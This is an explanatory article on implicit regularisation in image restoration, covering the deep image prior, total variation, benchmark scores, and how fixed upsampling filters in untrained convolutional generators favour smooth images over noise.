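# Implicit regularisation from network architecture: how the structure of an untrained generator biases the solutions it finds

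## Background: where a preference among solutions can come from

Implicit regularisation is a preference among solutions that nobody has written into the problem. Many settings of a neural network's adjustable numbers usually fit the same data equally well, but the common fitting procedures end up at some of them far more often than at others. This preference comes partly from the procedure and partly from the architecture, which is the layout of layers and connections that exists before fitting starts. The architecture's effect is easiest to see in image restoration. In *Deep Image Prior* (2017), Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky cleaned and completed pictures by fitting a randomly initialised network to the damaged picture alone, a method they named the deep image prior. Because the network was not trained on any other images, training data cannot explain its results.

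### Inverse problems and regularisers

Restoring an image means solving an inverse problem, which is to recover the original image x from a damaged measurement x0. The usual model is x0 = A(x) + n, where A is a known operation and n is noise. In denoising, A leaves the image unchanged, so noise is the only damage. In inpainting (filling in missing pixels), A deletes pixels, and in super-resolution, A shrinks the image.

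The measurement alone does not determine the image. When an image is enlarged fourfold in each direction, each known pixel corresponds to sixteen unknown ones, and infinitely many large images shrink to the same small one. In inpainting, any values in the hole agree with the data. In denoising, only the noisy image x0 matches the data perfectly, and the clean image is among the many that match approximately. Mathematicians call such problems ill-posed. The term also covers problems where a tiny change in the data can greatly change the reconstruction. Habring and Holler (2023), in *Neural-Network-Based Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, count magnetic resonance imaging and computed tomography among the ill-posed problems.

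The standard remedy is to add a second criterion and to minimise, over all images x,

E(x; x0) + R(x).

The data term E measures the misfit, for example the sum of squared differences between A(x) and x0. The regulariser R gives each image a penalty that does not depend on the measurement, low for the kind of image one expects and high for the rest. (There is a probabilistic reading too. If R is minus the logarithm of the probability one gave each image beforehand, and E does the same for the noise, the minimiser is the most probable image given the data.)

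The classic example is total variation, which Rudin, Osher and Fatemi proposed in 1992. It adds up the jumps in brightness between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ √( (x[i+1, j] − x[i, j])² + (x[i, j+1] − x[i, j])² ),

usually with a factor λ in front that sets how much the penalty counts against the misfit. Take a single row of 100 pixels. Noise that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 makes 99 jumps of 0.2, a total variation of 19.8. A clean edge from 0 to 1 costs only 1, and so does a gradual ramp from 0 to 1, however wide. If one squared the jumps instead, the edge would still cost 1 but a ramp of ten equal steps would cost 0.1, and minimising that penalty blurs edges.

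Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues (2009), in *An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis*, show the blurring on a noisy white square, then work out by hand what total variation does to a perfect one-dimensional step from 0 to 1. When λ is below one half, the result is a step from λ to 1 − λ, so the edge stays sharp and in the same place but loses contrast. When λ is one half or more, the result is uniform grey.

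Inpainting shows the role of a regulariser most clearly. Getreuer (2012), in *Rudin–Osher–Fatemi Total Variation Denoising using Split Bregman*, treats inpainting as the case where the data term has zero weight in the missing region, so the penalty alone determines the pixels there. An untrained network also fills in the missing region, but without an explicit penalty R.

### Generators and how to fit them

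A generator is a network that maps a code z to an output x = f_θ(z), where θ denotes the network's adjustable weights. For an untrained generator, the code is usually a block of random noise, drawn once and then fixed. One then searches over weights instead of images, minimising E(f_θ(z); x0) without the regulariser R.

Most of the weights in an image generator are in convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, say 3 × 3, across an image and outputs the weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. If all nine weights are 1/9, it blurs the image; some other values pick out edges. The same nine weights are used at every position, and each output depends only on a small neighbourhood. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes this sharing and locality as an explicit bias towards grid-structured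 data such as images. A layer that connected every pixel of a 256 × 256 image to every pixel of another would need about 4.3 billion weights instead of nine. Between convolutions, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to each value, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Upsampling enlarges a grid of values, usually with a filter whose weights are fixed. Linear interpolation, for instance, puts a 15 between a 10 and a 20. In an encoder-decoder network, the encoder shrinks the input over several layers and the decoder enlarges it again, so the middle layers hold only a coarse version. Skip connections carry values from an encoder layer to a decoder layer of the same size, so fine detail can bypass the middle layers. The U-Net, a common choice for restoration, is an encoder-decoder with skip connections.

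The fitting is gradient descent or some variant of it. Starting from random weights, the computer calculates how the misfit would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a short way downhill:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇E(θ(t)),

where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form for training on a dataset, estimates the slope from a few examples at a time. Adam, another popular optimiser, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradient.

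A network is over-parameterised if it has more weights than there are values to fit, and under-parameterised if it has fewer. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 values. The default network of Ulyanov and colleagues has about two million weights, while the deep decoder, a smaller untrained generator that Habring and Holler review alongside it, has roughly 25,000 in its smaller standard size. An under-parameterised network cannot match most images exactly, but the two-million-weight network can match almost any image, including its noise, given enough steps. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, therefore still treat early stopping, which means halting the fit before the noise gets in, as essential. Counting weights is only a rule of thumb, because a network whose two million weights all fed into a single grey level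 could produce only uniform images.

Researchers mostly score restorations by peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE).

MSE is the mean squared error against the clean image, and MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 for ordinary 8-bit images. Noise with a standard deviation of 25, a common test level, gives an MSE of 625. Since 255²/625 is about 104, the noisy image scores 20.2 dB. A restoration that cuts the MSE tenfold, to 62.5, scores 30.2 dB, and each halving of the MSE adds about 3 dB. Computing PSNR requires the clean image, so an experimenter can use it to find the best moment to stop on a test picture, but a user who has only a damaged photograph cannot.

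### Reach, volume and order

A toy generator helps to show where a preference can enter. It has two weights, a and b, and produces a two-pixel image:

x1 = 3a + b, x2 = 3a − b.

The weight a has a strong effect on the common brightness, and b has a weaker effect on the contrast. Suppose the first pixel measures 10 and the second is missing.

A preference can come from the network's reach, the set of outputs it can produce at all. Without b, the toy can produce only uniform images, so the missing pixel has to be 10. Ulyanov and colleagues express this as a regulariser R that is zero for every image the network can produce and infinite for every other. In *Deep neural network yields regularization for ill-posed inverse problems*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) use reach by enlarging a network in width and depth until its misfit falls to the noise level, so the network's size plays the role that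 λ plays in total variation. They prove that this process ends after finitely many rounds and that the reconstructions converge as the noise vanishes.

The architecture alone determines reach, provided the code is fixed and the weights can take any value. Zhu and colleagues also cap the size of the weights, so their cap also affects which images are within reach. When b is restored to the toy example, every two-pixel image is within reach, and reach no longer narrows down the missing pixel. Large over-parameterised generators are close to that situation.

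Even so, some outputs are produced by far more weight settings than others. If we draw weights at random, the frequency of an output measures the volume of weight space that produces it. In the toy, if we draw a and b independently from a standard normal distribution and keep only the draws that put x1 at 10, or arbitrarily close to it, the missing pixel averages 8, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, without any optimiser. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, define the same quantity for classifiers as the prior P(f), the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, define architectural bias as the bias that random weights produce, which they measure by drawing networks at random and keeping the ones that fit, a method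 they call guess and check.

Volume is architectural in that it does not depend on the optimiser, but it does depend on the chosen distribution of the weights. If b is drawn with three times the spread, the average for the missing pixel drops from 8 to 0. The effect of this choice varies between networks. Mingard and colleagues sampled small networks that sort the 128 possible strings of seven bits into two classes, and found a strong bias towards simple rules. A wider weight distribution weakened this bias when the nonlinear function was tanh, but barely changed it when the function was ReLU.

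An optimiser follows a path through the weight space rather than sampling it, and the result depends on which outputs come early on that path. Suppose the toy model starts at a = b = 0 and gradient descent fits the visible pixel. The slope for a is always three times the slope for b, so the weights arrive at a = 3 and b = 1, and the missing pixel comes out at 8. Adam evens out the two step sizes, so both weights arrive at 2.5 and the missing pixel comes out at 5. Both runs use the same network and data, and both fit the visible pixel exactly.

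Without the generator, gradient descent on the pixels never moves the missing pixel from its starting value, as Ulyanov and colleagues point out for inpainting in general. Switching to Adam makes no difference. The order in which solutions are reached therefore depends on both the architecture and the optimiser. The architecture determines how far a change in each weight shifts each pixel, the optimiser determines how far each weight moves, and these effects combine to determine the path.

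The order in which gradient descent corrects errors matters even when both pixels are visible and only one perfect fit exists. In the toy example, it corrects the average of the two pixels nine times as fast as their difference, so a run that starts from zero weights and ends early gets the brightness about right but has too little contrast. Ulyanov and colleagues describe limiting the number of steps as restricting the search to images whose weights are not too far from the random start. This amounts to giving the network a smaller reach, whose size depends on the stopping time.

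Part of this division is older than deep learning. Gordon and Desjardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, separated representational bias, which defines the available hypotheses, from procedural bias, which determines the order of the search, and warned that the two might reinforce each other or conflict. Volume has no obvious place in their scheme. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes a similar split, in which the architecture determines the class of functions and the optimiser selects one from it. This is too simple for generators, because the architecture also affects which function the optimiser selects.

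### Telling the sources apart by experiment

The result of a fit depends on the architecture, the optimiser, the stopping time and the initialisation (the starting weights). An experimenter can isolate the contribution of one by varying it while holding the other three fixed. If a preference disappears when the same run continues for longer, it depended on the stopping time. The architecture alone cannot account for a preference that changes when only the optimiser changes.

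Stopping time is hard to hold fixed when comparing networks. In *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025) denoised four photographs of cats with the same network, starting weights, code and Adam settings, and PSNR peaked at a different step for each photograph. "The same stopping time" can therefore mean the same number of steps or the best step of each run, and these two definitions may rank a pair of networks differently.

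The effect of initialisation is easy to overlook and can be large. Peleg and Hein trained a small convolutional classifier with SGD on 16 images of handwritten digits. Changing only the distribution of the starting weights raised average test accuracy from 83.6% to 96.3%. Bencomo and colleagues optimised the starting weights over many related tasks, a technique called meta-learning. On one task, learning a concept from five example images, four architectures with random starting weights scored between 63.5% and 71.7%. With meta-learned starting weights they scored between 82.3% and 85.8%, so the gap between architectures shrank from about eight points to three and a half. The comparison changed more than the starting weights, because the meta-learning also set the step size for each weight, and the meta-learned networks took a single step where the others took 200.

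Architecture is probably the hardest of the four to vary on its own, and for that reason the diffusion paper uses only U-Nets. A wider or deeper network has a different number of weights, so two architectures cannot start from the same weights, though they can draw their starting weights by the same method. A step size that works well for one network may also work poorly for the other.

Varying one factor at a time has a further limit, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. In the toy example, changing the optimiser moves the missing pixel from 8 to 5 with the generator, but has no effect when the search runs over bare pixels. An experimenter who tried only the bare pixels would conclude that the optimiser is irrelevant. A comparison of optimisers holds for the architecture, starting weights and stopping rule used in that experiment, and it is stronger evidence if someone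 has repeated it with others.

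## Restoring an image with a network that has never seen data

The deep image prior restores a damaged image by fitting a network with random initial weights to that image alone for a few thousand steps. Ulyanov and colleagues described it in a 2018 conference paper and a longer 2020 journal version. Both versions report the same main results, but they define "prior" differently, and only the later definition fits those results.

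### The procedure

The code z comes first. For most tasks it has the same height and width as the image and 32 channels, meaning 32 numbers at each pixel position, all drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. The network is an encoder-decoder that shrinks its input in five stages and enlarges it again in five, with 128 filters at each stage. The skip connections are only four channels wide. The two million or so weights start at random values, and then a loop begins:

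1. The network computes an image x = f_θ(z).
2. The data term E(x; x0) measures the misfit to the damaged image x0.
3. Adam changes every weight slightly to lower the misfit.

After a preset number of steps (1,800 for denoising, 2,000 for fourfold super-resolution) the loop stops, and the latest x is the restored image.

Most of the recipe stays the same from task to task, but the data term changes:

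- Denoising: E = ‖x − x0‖², the squared distance to the noisy image.
- Super-resolution: E = ‖d(x) − x0‖², where d shrinks the large image to the size of the small one.
- Inpainting: E = ‖(x − x0) ⊙ m‖², where the mask m is 1 at known pixels and 0 at missing ones, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

Nothing in the denoising formula distinguishes the picture from the noise.

The published recipe also has an ingredient that these formulas leave out. At every step, Ulyanov and colleagues usually add fresh Gaussian noise to the code. Its standard deviation in the default settings is 1/30, slightly more than the spread of the code itself (0.029). *Unsupervised Learning with Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimator* makes much of this. That 2018 paper reports that the added noise "dramatically improves" performance and treats it as a change in the loss. If γ is the added noise and σ its standard deviation,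 the average misfit is, to first order,

‖x0 − f_θ(z)‖² + σ² × (the sum of the squared derivatives of f_θ with respect to z).

The second term penalises weights that make the image very sensitive to the code, so the method does contain a regulariser of sorts besides the architecture. It is weak, since Ulyanov and colleagues found that the network could still reduce its misfit to zero after enough steps, whatever the noise level.

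### A photograph, a noisy photograph, a shuffled photograph and pure noise

An untrained network can remove noise from an image even though it is able to reproduce that noise. To find out why, Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the same network to four targets: a photograph, the photograph with noise added, the photograph with its pixels randomly shuffled, and uniform random noise. Over successive steps, the error fell much faster for the first two targets than for the last two. They describe the network as having "high impedance to noise and low impedance to signal".

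The shuffled photograph has exactly the same pixel values as the original, in different places, so a uniform grey picture differs from both by the same amount. Pure noise would be a poor control by itself, because it differs from a photograph in colours, average brightness and contrast as well as layout.

If gradient descent adjusted the pixels directly, starting from grey, instead of training a generator, each pixel would approach its target independently of its neighbours, and the two error curves would be identical. A network whose last layer gave each pixel its own independently drawn weights would not favour the original either, at least on average, because nothing in that layer would distinguish neighbouring pixels from distant ones. The gap between the curves must therefore come from the way a convolutional generator links nearby pixels.

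The experiment used only one photograph, and shuffling destroys edges, textures and gradual shading together, so the result cannot show which of them the network fits quickly. The network might fit a blurred blob even faster. Yokota, Hontani and colleagues (2019), in *Manifold Modeling in Embedded Space*, call this kind of evidence "toy experiments" and write that most researchers could not be fully convinced by it. They wanted a description of the prior as plain as "smoothness" or "sparseness". They propose that small patches of a natural image resemble one another so closely that a few numbers can describe each patch. A simpler network they built on this idea restored images about as well as the deep image prior. The more common explanation is spectral bias, the tendency to fit smooth, low-frequency content before fine detail.

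For denoising, the second target matters most, because it contains both a picture and noise. The network fits the picture quickly and the noise slowly, so for part of the run the output contains most of the picture and little of the noise. Ulyanov and colleagues show this with a heavily compressed JPEG, which has the usual blocks and halos. After 100 steps the output is still crude, after 2,400 it has most of the detail and few of the compression artefacts, and after 50,000 the artefacts are back.

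### Two meanings of "prior"

The 2018 paper first defines its prior R as zero for every image that the network can produce with some choice of weights, and infinite for all other images. This hardly restricts a network that can fit noise. If the network can produce the noisy image x0, then R(x0) = 0 and E(x0; x0) = 0, so x0 is the best possible solution. At the test noise level of 25, returning x0 unchanged would score 20.2 dB, compared with the reported 29.22 dB.

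Inpainting causes a similar difficulty, because this definition gives no reason to prefer one filling over another. In *Deep Image Prior Supplementary Material*, several architectures reconstruct the same picture from 2% of its pixels. Each reaches a minimum of the data term, but they fill in the missing 98% differently. If all these networks can produce nearly any image, they have nearly the same prior under the first definition, which therefore cannot explain the differences.

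The other reading appears later in the 2018 paper, in the discussion of stopping, and the 2020 version makes it part of the definition. R is now zero only for images that the network can produce with weights "not too far from random initialization". With unlimited weights, the two-pixel toy generator from the background section can produce any pair of values. If its weights have to stay within a distance of 1 from zero, it can change the brightness of both pixels together by as much as 3, but it can shift them in opposite directions, which changes the contrast, by only 1.

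This reading explains much more, but it means the prior no longer depends on the architecture alone. The starting weights, step size, number of steps and optimiser all affect which images are close enough, and later work found that the choice of Adam matters in particular. The reading is also a loose description of the method, because a run that stops at step 1,800 ends at a point on the optimisation path, which is not necessarily the best-fitting image within some radius.

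Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction* that any fit with only a data term will overfit noise, with or without a network, and that stopping such a fit early is a classical method. For denoising, however, early stopping achieves nothing without a generator. Gradient descent on the pixels directly, starting from black, passes through darker copies of the noisy image in which picture and noise have faded equally, so stopping early helps only if something makes the two appear at different speeds.

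### Denoising scores

Ulyanov and colleagues tested denoising on nine standard colour images with noise of standard deviation 25. The plain output after 1,800 steps averaged 29.22 dB, with a mean squared error about an eighth of the noisy input's. Taking a running average of the outputs from the last steps raised the score to 30.43 dB, and also averaging two complete runs raised it to 31.00 dB.

Two other methods in the comparison also need no training set. Non-local means, which averages pixels whose surroundings look alike, scored 30.26 dB, a decibel better than the network's plain output. CBM3D, a 2007 method that collects similar patches from across the image and filters them as a group, scored 31.42 dB, which was also better than the network's best variant. Averaging cut the plain output's squared error by about a third, so at least that much of the error came from the fluctuations of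 the fit and the random draws rather than from a fixed preference of the architecture.

These scores come from a fixed number of steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Pooling-Based Context Modeling for Convolution-Free Deep Image Prior*, reran the method on a nine-image colour set and measured 30.21 dB at the best step of each run, compared with 29.59 dB at a fixed 3,000 steps. According to Arridge and colleagues, the right number of steps depends strongly on the task, the architecture, the noise level and the optimiser, and nobody knows it in advance.

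If one knows the noise level, one can simply stop when the misfit has fallen to it. Huang and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require knowing the noise level. The three colour channels of a photograph have similar content but largely independent noise, so one can compare, say, the network's red output with the noisy green channel and stop when the difference is smallest. On 68 photographs with heavy Gaussian noise, the result was on average 0.16 dB worse than at the best step, compared with 1.24 dB worse for a leading older rule based on how much the output fluctuates. On 100 pictures of buildings and streets, the losses were 0.18 and 2.75 dB.

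Results on real camera noise are more favourable to the method. On one such benchmark, Ulyanov and colleagues report 41.95 dB for their network and 30.13 dB for CBM3D. Two other untrained architectures scored far lower than theirs, with 35.05 dB for a U-Net with wide skip connections and 31.95 dB for a ResNet without them. They suspect that the U-Net fits too fast and the ResNet too slowly. If so, giving each network its own stopping time might remove some of the ten-decibel spread.

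On another set of 100 real noisy photographs, Kim and Lee measured 38.34 dB for the deep image prior, ahead of three newer methods that also learn from a single image (35.84 to 37.70 dB). They generally record the deep image prior's score at the best step of each run, which may give it an advantage in this comparison.

### Super-resolution scores

The super-resolution tests used two small standard sets of photographs, Set5 and Set14. Unlike the denoising tests, they include a row for minimising the same data term directly over the pixels, without a network or a regulariser. All scores are average PSNR in decibels.

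| Method | Learns from a dataset | Set5, 4× | Set14, 4× | Set5, 8× | Set14, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels fitted directly | no | 26.56 | 24.93 | 23.45 | 22.56 |
| Bicubic interpolation | no | 28.43 | 26.05 | 24.37 | 23.09 |
| Total variation | no | 28.85 | 26.42 | 24.87 | 23.48 |
| Deep image prior | no | 29.90 | 27.00 | 25.88 | 24.15 |
| LapSRN | yes | 31.58 | 28.13 | 26.10 | 24.35 |
| SRResNet | yes | 32.10 | 28.53 | – | – |

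On Set5 at fourfold enlargement, the deep image prior, which optimises a network's weights, scores 3.3 dB higher than optimising the pixels directly. Adding an explicit total variation penalty to the pixel optimisation gains 2.3 dB. The best trained network scores 2.2 dB higher than the deep image prior, so on this test the untrained network's structure accounts for about 60% of the gap between direct pixel optimisation and the best trained network. At eightfold enlargement, the trained LapSRN network's lead over the deep image prior shrinks to about 0.2 dB on both sets.

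The gain over bicubic interpolation varies widely between images. On Set5, the deep image prior is 4.1 dB better on the picture of a butterfly, which accounts for more than half of the total gain on the set, and 0.3 dB worse on the pictures of a baby and a head. *Deep Image Prior Supplementary Material* notes that the method does not aim to maximise PSNR, and Ulyanov and colleagues put more weight on how the pictures look. In their own results, they see neither the ripples that direct fitting leaves around edges nor the cartoon-like flatness that total variation produces.

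### Filling in missing pixels

Ulyanov and colleagues deleted half of the pixels at random from eleven test images and compared their method's restorations with those of convolutional sparse coding, which builds an image from a small set of local patterns. The untrained network scored higher on all eleven images, by 0.3 to 6.5 dB. On the standard test picture "Barbara", it scored 32.22 dB and convolutional sparse coding scored 28.14 dB.

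Filling a large hole is harder than filling scattered missing pixels, which always have known neighbours, and here the design of the network made a visible difference. Ulyanov and colleagues filled the same hole with encoder-decoders of depth 2, 4 and 6, a ResNet of depth 8, and a U-Net of depth 5. They found that deeper networks gave better fillings, and they call the U-Net's skip connections "highly detrimental". In the supplementary material, they suggest that with too many short paths from input to output, the network memorises individual pixels instead of picking up regular patterns.

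This evidence is weaker than the scores above. It consists of one picture, judged by eye, and the shallower networks were made by removing layers from the deep one, so they had fewer weights too. The finding about skip connections also doesn't carry over to other tasks. The default network for denoising and super-resolution has them, though they are narrow, and the 2020 version reports that hourglass networks with skip connections performed best in its restoration experiments.

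The step size and the input code z also affect how a hole fills in. With the same network, step sizes of 0.01 and 0.0001 gave clearly different results, as did different draws of z. For most large holes, Ulyanov and colleagues replaced the random code with two smooth ramps that encode each pixel's horizontal and vertical position. They count this input as part of the prior because the ramps themselves favour smooth images.

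### Looking inside a classifier

An untrained prior has a special use in studying networks that have been through training. Let Φ(x) be the values that some layer of an image classifier computes for an image x. Many images share the same values, and looking at them shows what the layer has kept and what it has thrown away. To find one, Ulyanov and colleagues minimise

E(x; x0) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x0)‖²

with x = f_θ(z) as before. A search over bare pixels tends to end at meaningless patterns that happen to produce the right values, so the search needs a prior of some kind.

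One could train a second network to turn layer values back into pictures. But if its reconstruction of a dog has a wet nose, we can't tell by looking whether the nose came from the layer under study or from the thousands of dogs in the second network's training set. An untrained generator favours certain kinds of image, but it has seen no data and cannot supply the particulars of an object, so these must come from Φ.

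In the experiments with AlexNet, an early image classifier, total variation gave noisy pictures for the deeper layers, while the untrained generator's pictures were often still recognisable. The trained inverter tended to produce blurred averages. These comparisons are visual, with no scores. In a related test, which synthesised images to strongly activate a chosen class, the untrained generator gave more interpretable pictures than total variation for AlexNet, but its advantage was less clear for VGG-16, a deeper classifier.

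### Where the method falls short

A generator trained on no other images can only extend what the damaged picture contains. It fills a hole with textures from the surrounding area, which works for a wall or a lawn. If the hole covers a face, the method has no information about the eyes, and Ulyanov and colleagues do not expect it to work. The generator has the same limitation in super-resolution, where networks trained on large collections can add plausible fine detail that is absent from the small image.

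The method is also slow, because every image requires a new fit. In 2018, each fit took several minutes on a graphics processor. Kim and Lee measured 33 seconds per image for 3,000 steps on 2026 hardware. Ulyanov and colleagues concede that a network trained for a particular task would give better results and run much faster.

The case for the method is stronger where training images are scarce, as in much of medical imaging, but it is still hard to know when to stop the optimisation. Arridge and colleagues reconstructed a walnut from X-ray measurements at 60 angles, and its outline was visible after 100 steps. The reconstruction was best fairly early in the run, then got worse even as its misfit to the measurements kept falling. An automatic stopping rule gave a better result than running to the end, but it still did not stop at the best reconstruction.

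## Which parts of the network carry the bias: upsampling, filters, depth and skip connections

A convolutional generator links neighbouring pixels in two ways. Its 3 × 3 filters mix nearby values with trainable weights, and its upsampling layers mix them with fixed weights. Either could explain why the network fits a photograph faster than a copy with its pixels shuffled. Experiments that remove or replace one part at a time indicate that most of the bias comes from the fixed upsampling filters. Trainable filters add a weaker bias that fades in very wide networks, while depth, width and skip connections largely determine how strongly upsampling biases the output.

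### Why pixelwise operations are not enough

Without either link, a generator has no preference for a photograph over its shuffled version. Suppose a network works at full image size throughout and treats each pixel separately. Every pixel p starts with its own 32 code numbers, z_p, and each layer takes weighted sums of that pixel's numbers and applies ReLU, using the same weights everywhere. Programmers call these operations 1 × 1 convolutions. The misfit is

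E(θ) = Σ_p (g_θ(z_p) − y_p)²,

where y_p is the target value and g_θ is the small network that all pixels share. The position of a pixel appears nowhere in this sum. Shuffling the image only pairs each target with a different code, and since the codes are independent draws from one distribution, the new pairing is as likely as the old one. On average, the two fits therefore have the same error curve, with gradient descent or with Adam. Many generators also normalise each channel by its mean and variance over the image, but neither quantity depends on the order of the pixels.

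The deep decoder uses only these operations and upsampling. Heckel and Hand (2019), in *Deep Decoder*, point out that only upsampling then couples pixels, so any preference for the unshuffled photograph must come from upsampling.

The argument fails if neighbouring pixels start from similar codes, as in a coordinate network, where each pixel's code is its position in the image. Shuffling the picture then means that similar codes no longer go with similar colours, so even a pixelwise network can be biased towards the original. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, denoised nine small images with a coordinate network. At the best step of each run, it averaged 27.58 dB, compared with 27.47 dB for the deep image prior. Two encoder-decoders with a random code and fully connected layers, which have no built-in bias towards linking neighbouring pixels, reached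 only 20.54 dB with 128 units per layer and 19.17 dB with 2,048.

### What upsampling does to frequencies

The permutation argument shows that some link between pixels is necessary, but not why upsampling should favour smooth images. Explaining that requires looking at frequencies.

Doubling the length of a signal takes two steps. The first inserts a zero after every value, and the second slides a filter along the result to fill the gaps. Nearest-neighbour upsampling, which simply repeats each value, uses the filter (1, 1), and linear interpolation uses (½, 1, ½). Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Upsampling*, work out the first step with the discrete Fourier transform, which writes a signal as a sum of waves. For a signal x(0), …, x(N − 1), the strength of the wave with k cycles is

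X(k) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N).

After the zeros go in, the signal has 2N positions and only the even ones contribute:

X_up(k) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πik(2n)/(2N)) = X(k),

X_up(k + N) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N) e^(−2πin) = X(k).

The last step holds because e^(−2πin) equals 1 for every whole number n. The new spectrum therefore contains the old one twice, and slow waves appear as fast ones in the second copy. A constant signal 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant plus the fastest alternation possible on the grid.

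Take the repeating signal 1, 0, −1, 0. It is a cosine with one cycle every four samples, or a frequency of π/2 in radians per sample. At twice the length it should have one cycle every eight samples, a frequency of π/4. Inserting zeros gives

½ cos(πn/4) + ½ cos(3πn/4),

so the wanted tone comes with an equally strong copy at 3π/4. The filter then multiplies each tone by its response at that frequency ω, which is 2 cos(ω/2) for nearest-neighbour upsampling and 1 + cos ω for linear interpolation.

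| Step | Eight output values | Wanted tone | Copy | Copy as share of wanted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros inserted | 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 41% |
| Linear | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 17% |

Linear interpolation removes more of the copy than nearest-neighbour upsampling does, but it also weakens the wanted tone a little more. Both filters work better on slower tones. If the original has one cycle every sixteen samples, nearest-neighbour upsampling reduces the copy to about 10% and linear interpolation reduces it to about 1%. At a frequency of π, where the signal alternates from one pixel to the next, both filters have a response of zero.

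A generator with five upsampling layers applies such a filter five times, but the layers in between can add high frequencies back. ReLU, for instance, cuts off the lower half of a cosine and leaves corners, which contain higher frequencies than the cosine. Liu and colleagues describe the final image as a balance between layers that generate high frequencies and upsampling that attenuates them. The upsampling factor also matters. Chakrabarty and Maji compared factors of 4 and 32 and found that the larger one gave a smoother output after 500 steps.

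### Removing and replacing the upsampling

To test this account, Liu and colleagues started from a six-layer decoder-only network with 128 filters of size 3 × 3 in each layer. The network still removed noise when they replaced these with 1 × 1 filters, but denoising became much worse when they also removed the upsampling, as the permutation argument predicts. Using fewer layers did not restore denoising, so having few weights cannot make up for the lack of an operation that links pixels.

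They also tried 3 × 3 filters without upsampling. This network denoised somewhat, but only with early stopping. Adding layers raised its best score but made it fit noise sooner. With both upsampling and 3 × 3 filters, the best score was higher and the output stayed clean for longer.

A transposed convolution, a common alternative to interpolation, inserts the same zeros but follows them with a trainable filter. In the experiments, it fitted noise faster than bilinear upsampling (linear interpolation in both directions). The frequency analysis suggests that this is because a trainable filter need not suppress the unwanted copy, whose high frequencies can help to match noise.

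The clearest test changes only the strength of the fixed filter, using a series of filters that Liu and colleagues designed by hand. On finely textured images, the best score came at step 2,424 with nearest-neighbour upsampling and at step 4,957, almost the end of the run, with the strongest filter in the comparison. On coarser images, the shift was smaller and less regular, from step 1,783 to step 2,214. A filter that reduced high frequencies by about 100 dB needed no early stopping, but it blurred the picture and scored worst. Bilinear upsampling and a 60 dB filter worked well on both kinds of image.

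Shi, Mettes and colleagues (2021), in *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found a similar optimum with a Gaussian filter of adjustable width. With width 0, which leaves the inserted zeros unfilled, the network converged fast but restored the image poorly. Width 1 slowed the fit by smoothing too much, while width 0.5 scored well and converged fast. They had also limited how strongly the convolutional layers could amplify their input, so this evidence about upsampling comes from a network that already had another limit on fitting noise.

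The position of the upsampling matters too. Upsampling close to the input led to overfitting at every enlargement factor that Liu and colleagues tried, presumably because many later layers could add high frequencies again. A single large enlargement near the output, for example by a factor of 32, gave over-smoothed images.

### Fixed and trainable filters

Upsampling both enlarges the grid and smooths it, and these experiments do not fully separate the two effects. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, compared four generators, each with five layers:

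- 1 × 1 filters with bilinear upsampling, as in the deep decoder;
- 1 × 1 filters with the same interpolation filter, but no enlargement;
- trainable convolutions without enlargement;
- trainable transposed convolutions, which enlarge the grid.

One experiment used plain gradient descent to fit generators with fixed or trainable filters to a synthetic head scan and to pure noise. The networks had 1, 4 or 16 times as many weights as output values. Both generators with fixed filters fitted the scan in less than a tenth of the steps they needed for noise. With trainable filters the gap was smaller, and in the highly over-parameterised networks it essentially vanished.

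The second generator never changes the size of its grid, so a fixed smoothing filter is enough to produce the bias without upsampling. Upsampling matters in practice because it is how such a filter usually enters an image generator, often without the designer thinking of it as a filter.

The head scan is an easy target because it is mostly flat regions, but Heckel and Soltanolkotabi repeated the bilinear case with 100 photographs and again found a large gap between image and noise. They also tried a checkerboard of pixels alternating between 1 and 0, which the network fitted as slowly as noise even though the pattern is perfectly regular. This suggests that the network favours smoothness rather than regular structure in general, two explanations that the shuffled-photograph experiment could not separate. The checkerboard is a constant plus exactly the alternation for which the interpolation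 filters have zero response.

Trainable filters still contribute to the bias. Chakrabarty and Maji fitted one-dimensional networks to the sum of two sine waves, with 5 and 50 cycles. A ten-layer convolutional encoder-decoder with 256 channels matched the slow wave after 45 steps and the fast one after 151. When they replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers, the errors of both waves fell at the same rate, whatever the depth or width. This change removes both weight sharing and the restriction to a small neighbourhood, so the experiment does not show which of them matters.

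Shi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by removing only the upsampling from a convolutional decoder. They divided the image's frequencies into five bands and tracked how closely the output matched the target in each. The network without upsampling still fitted low frequencies first, but it fitted high ones sooner than the full decoder did, and its best PSNR was lower.

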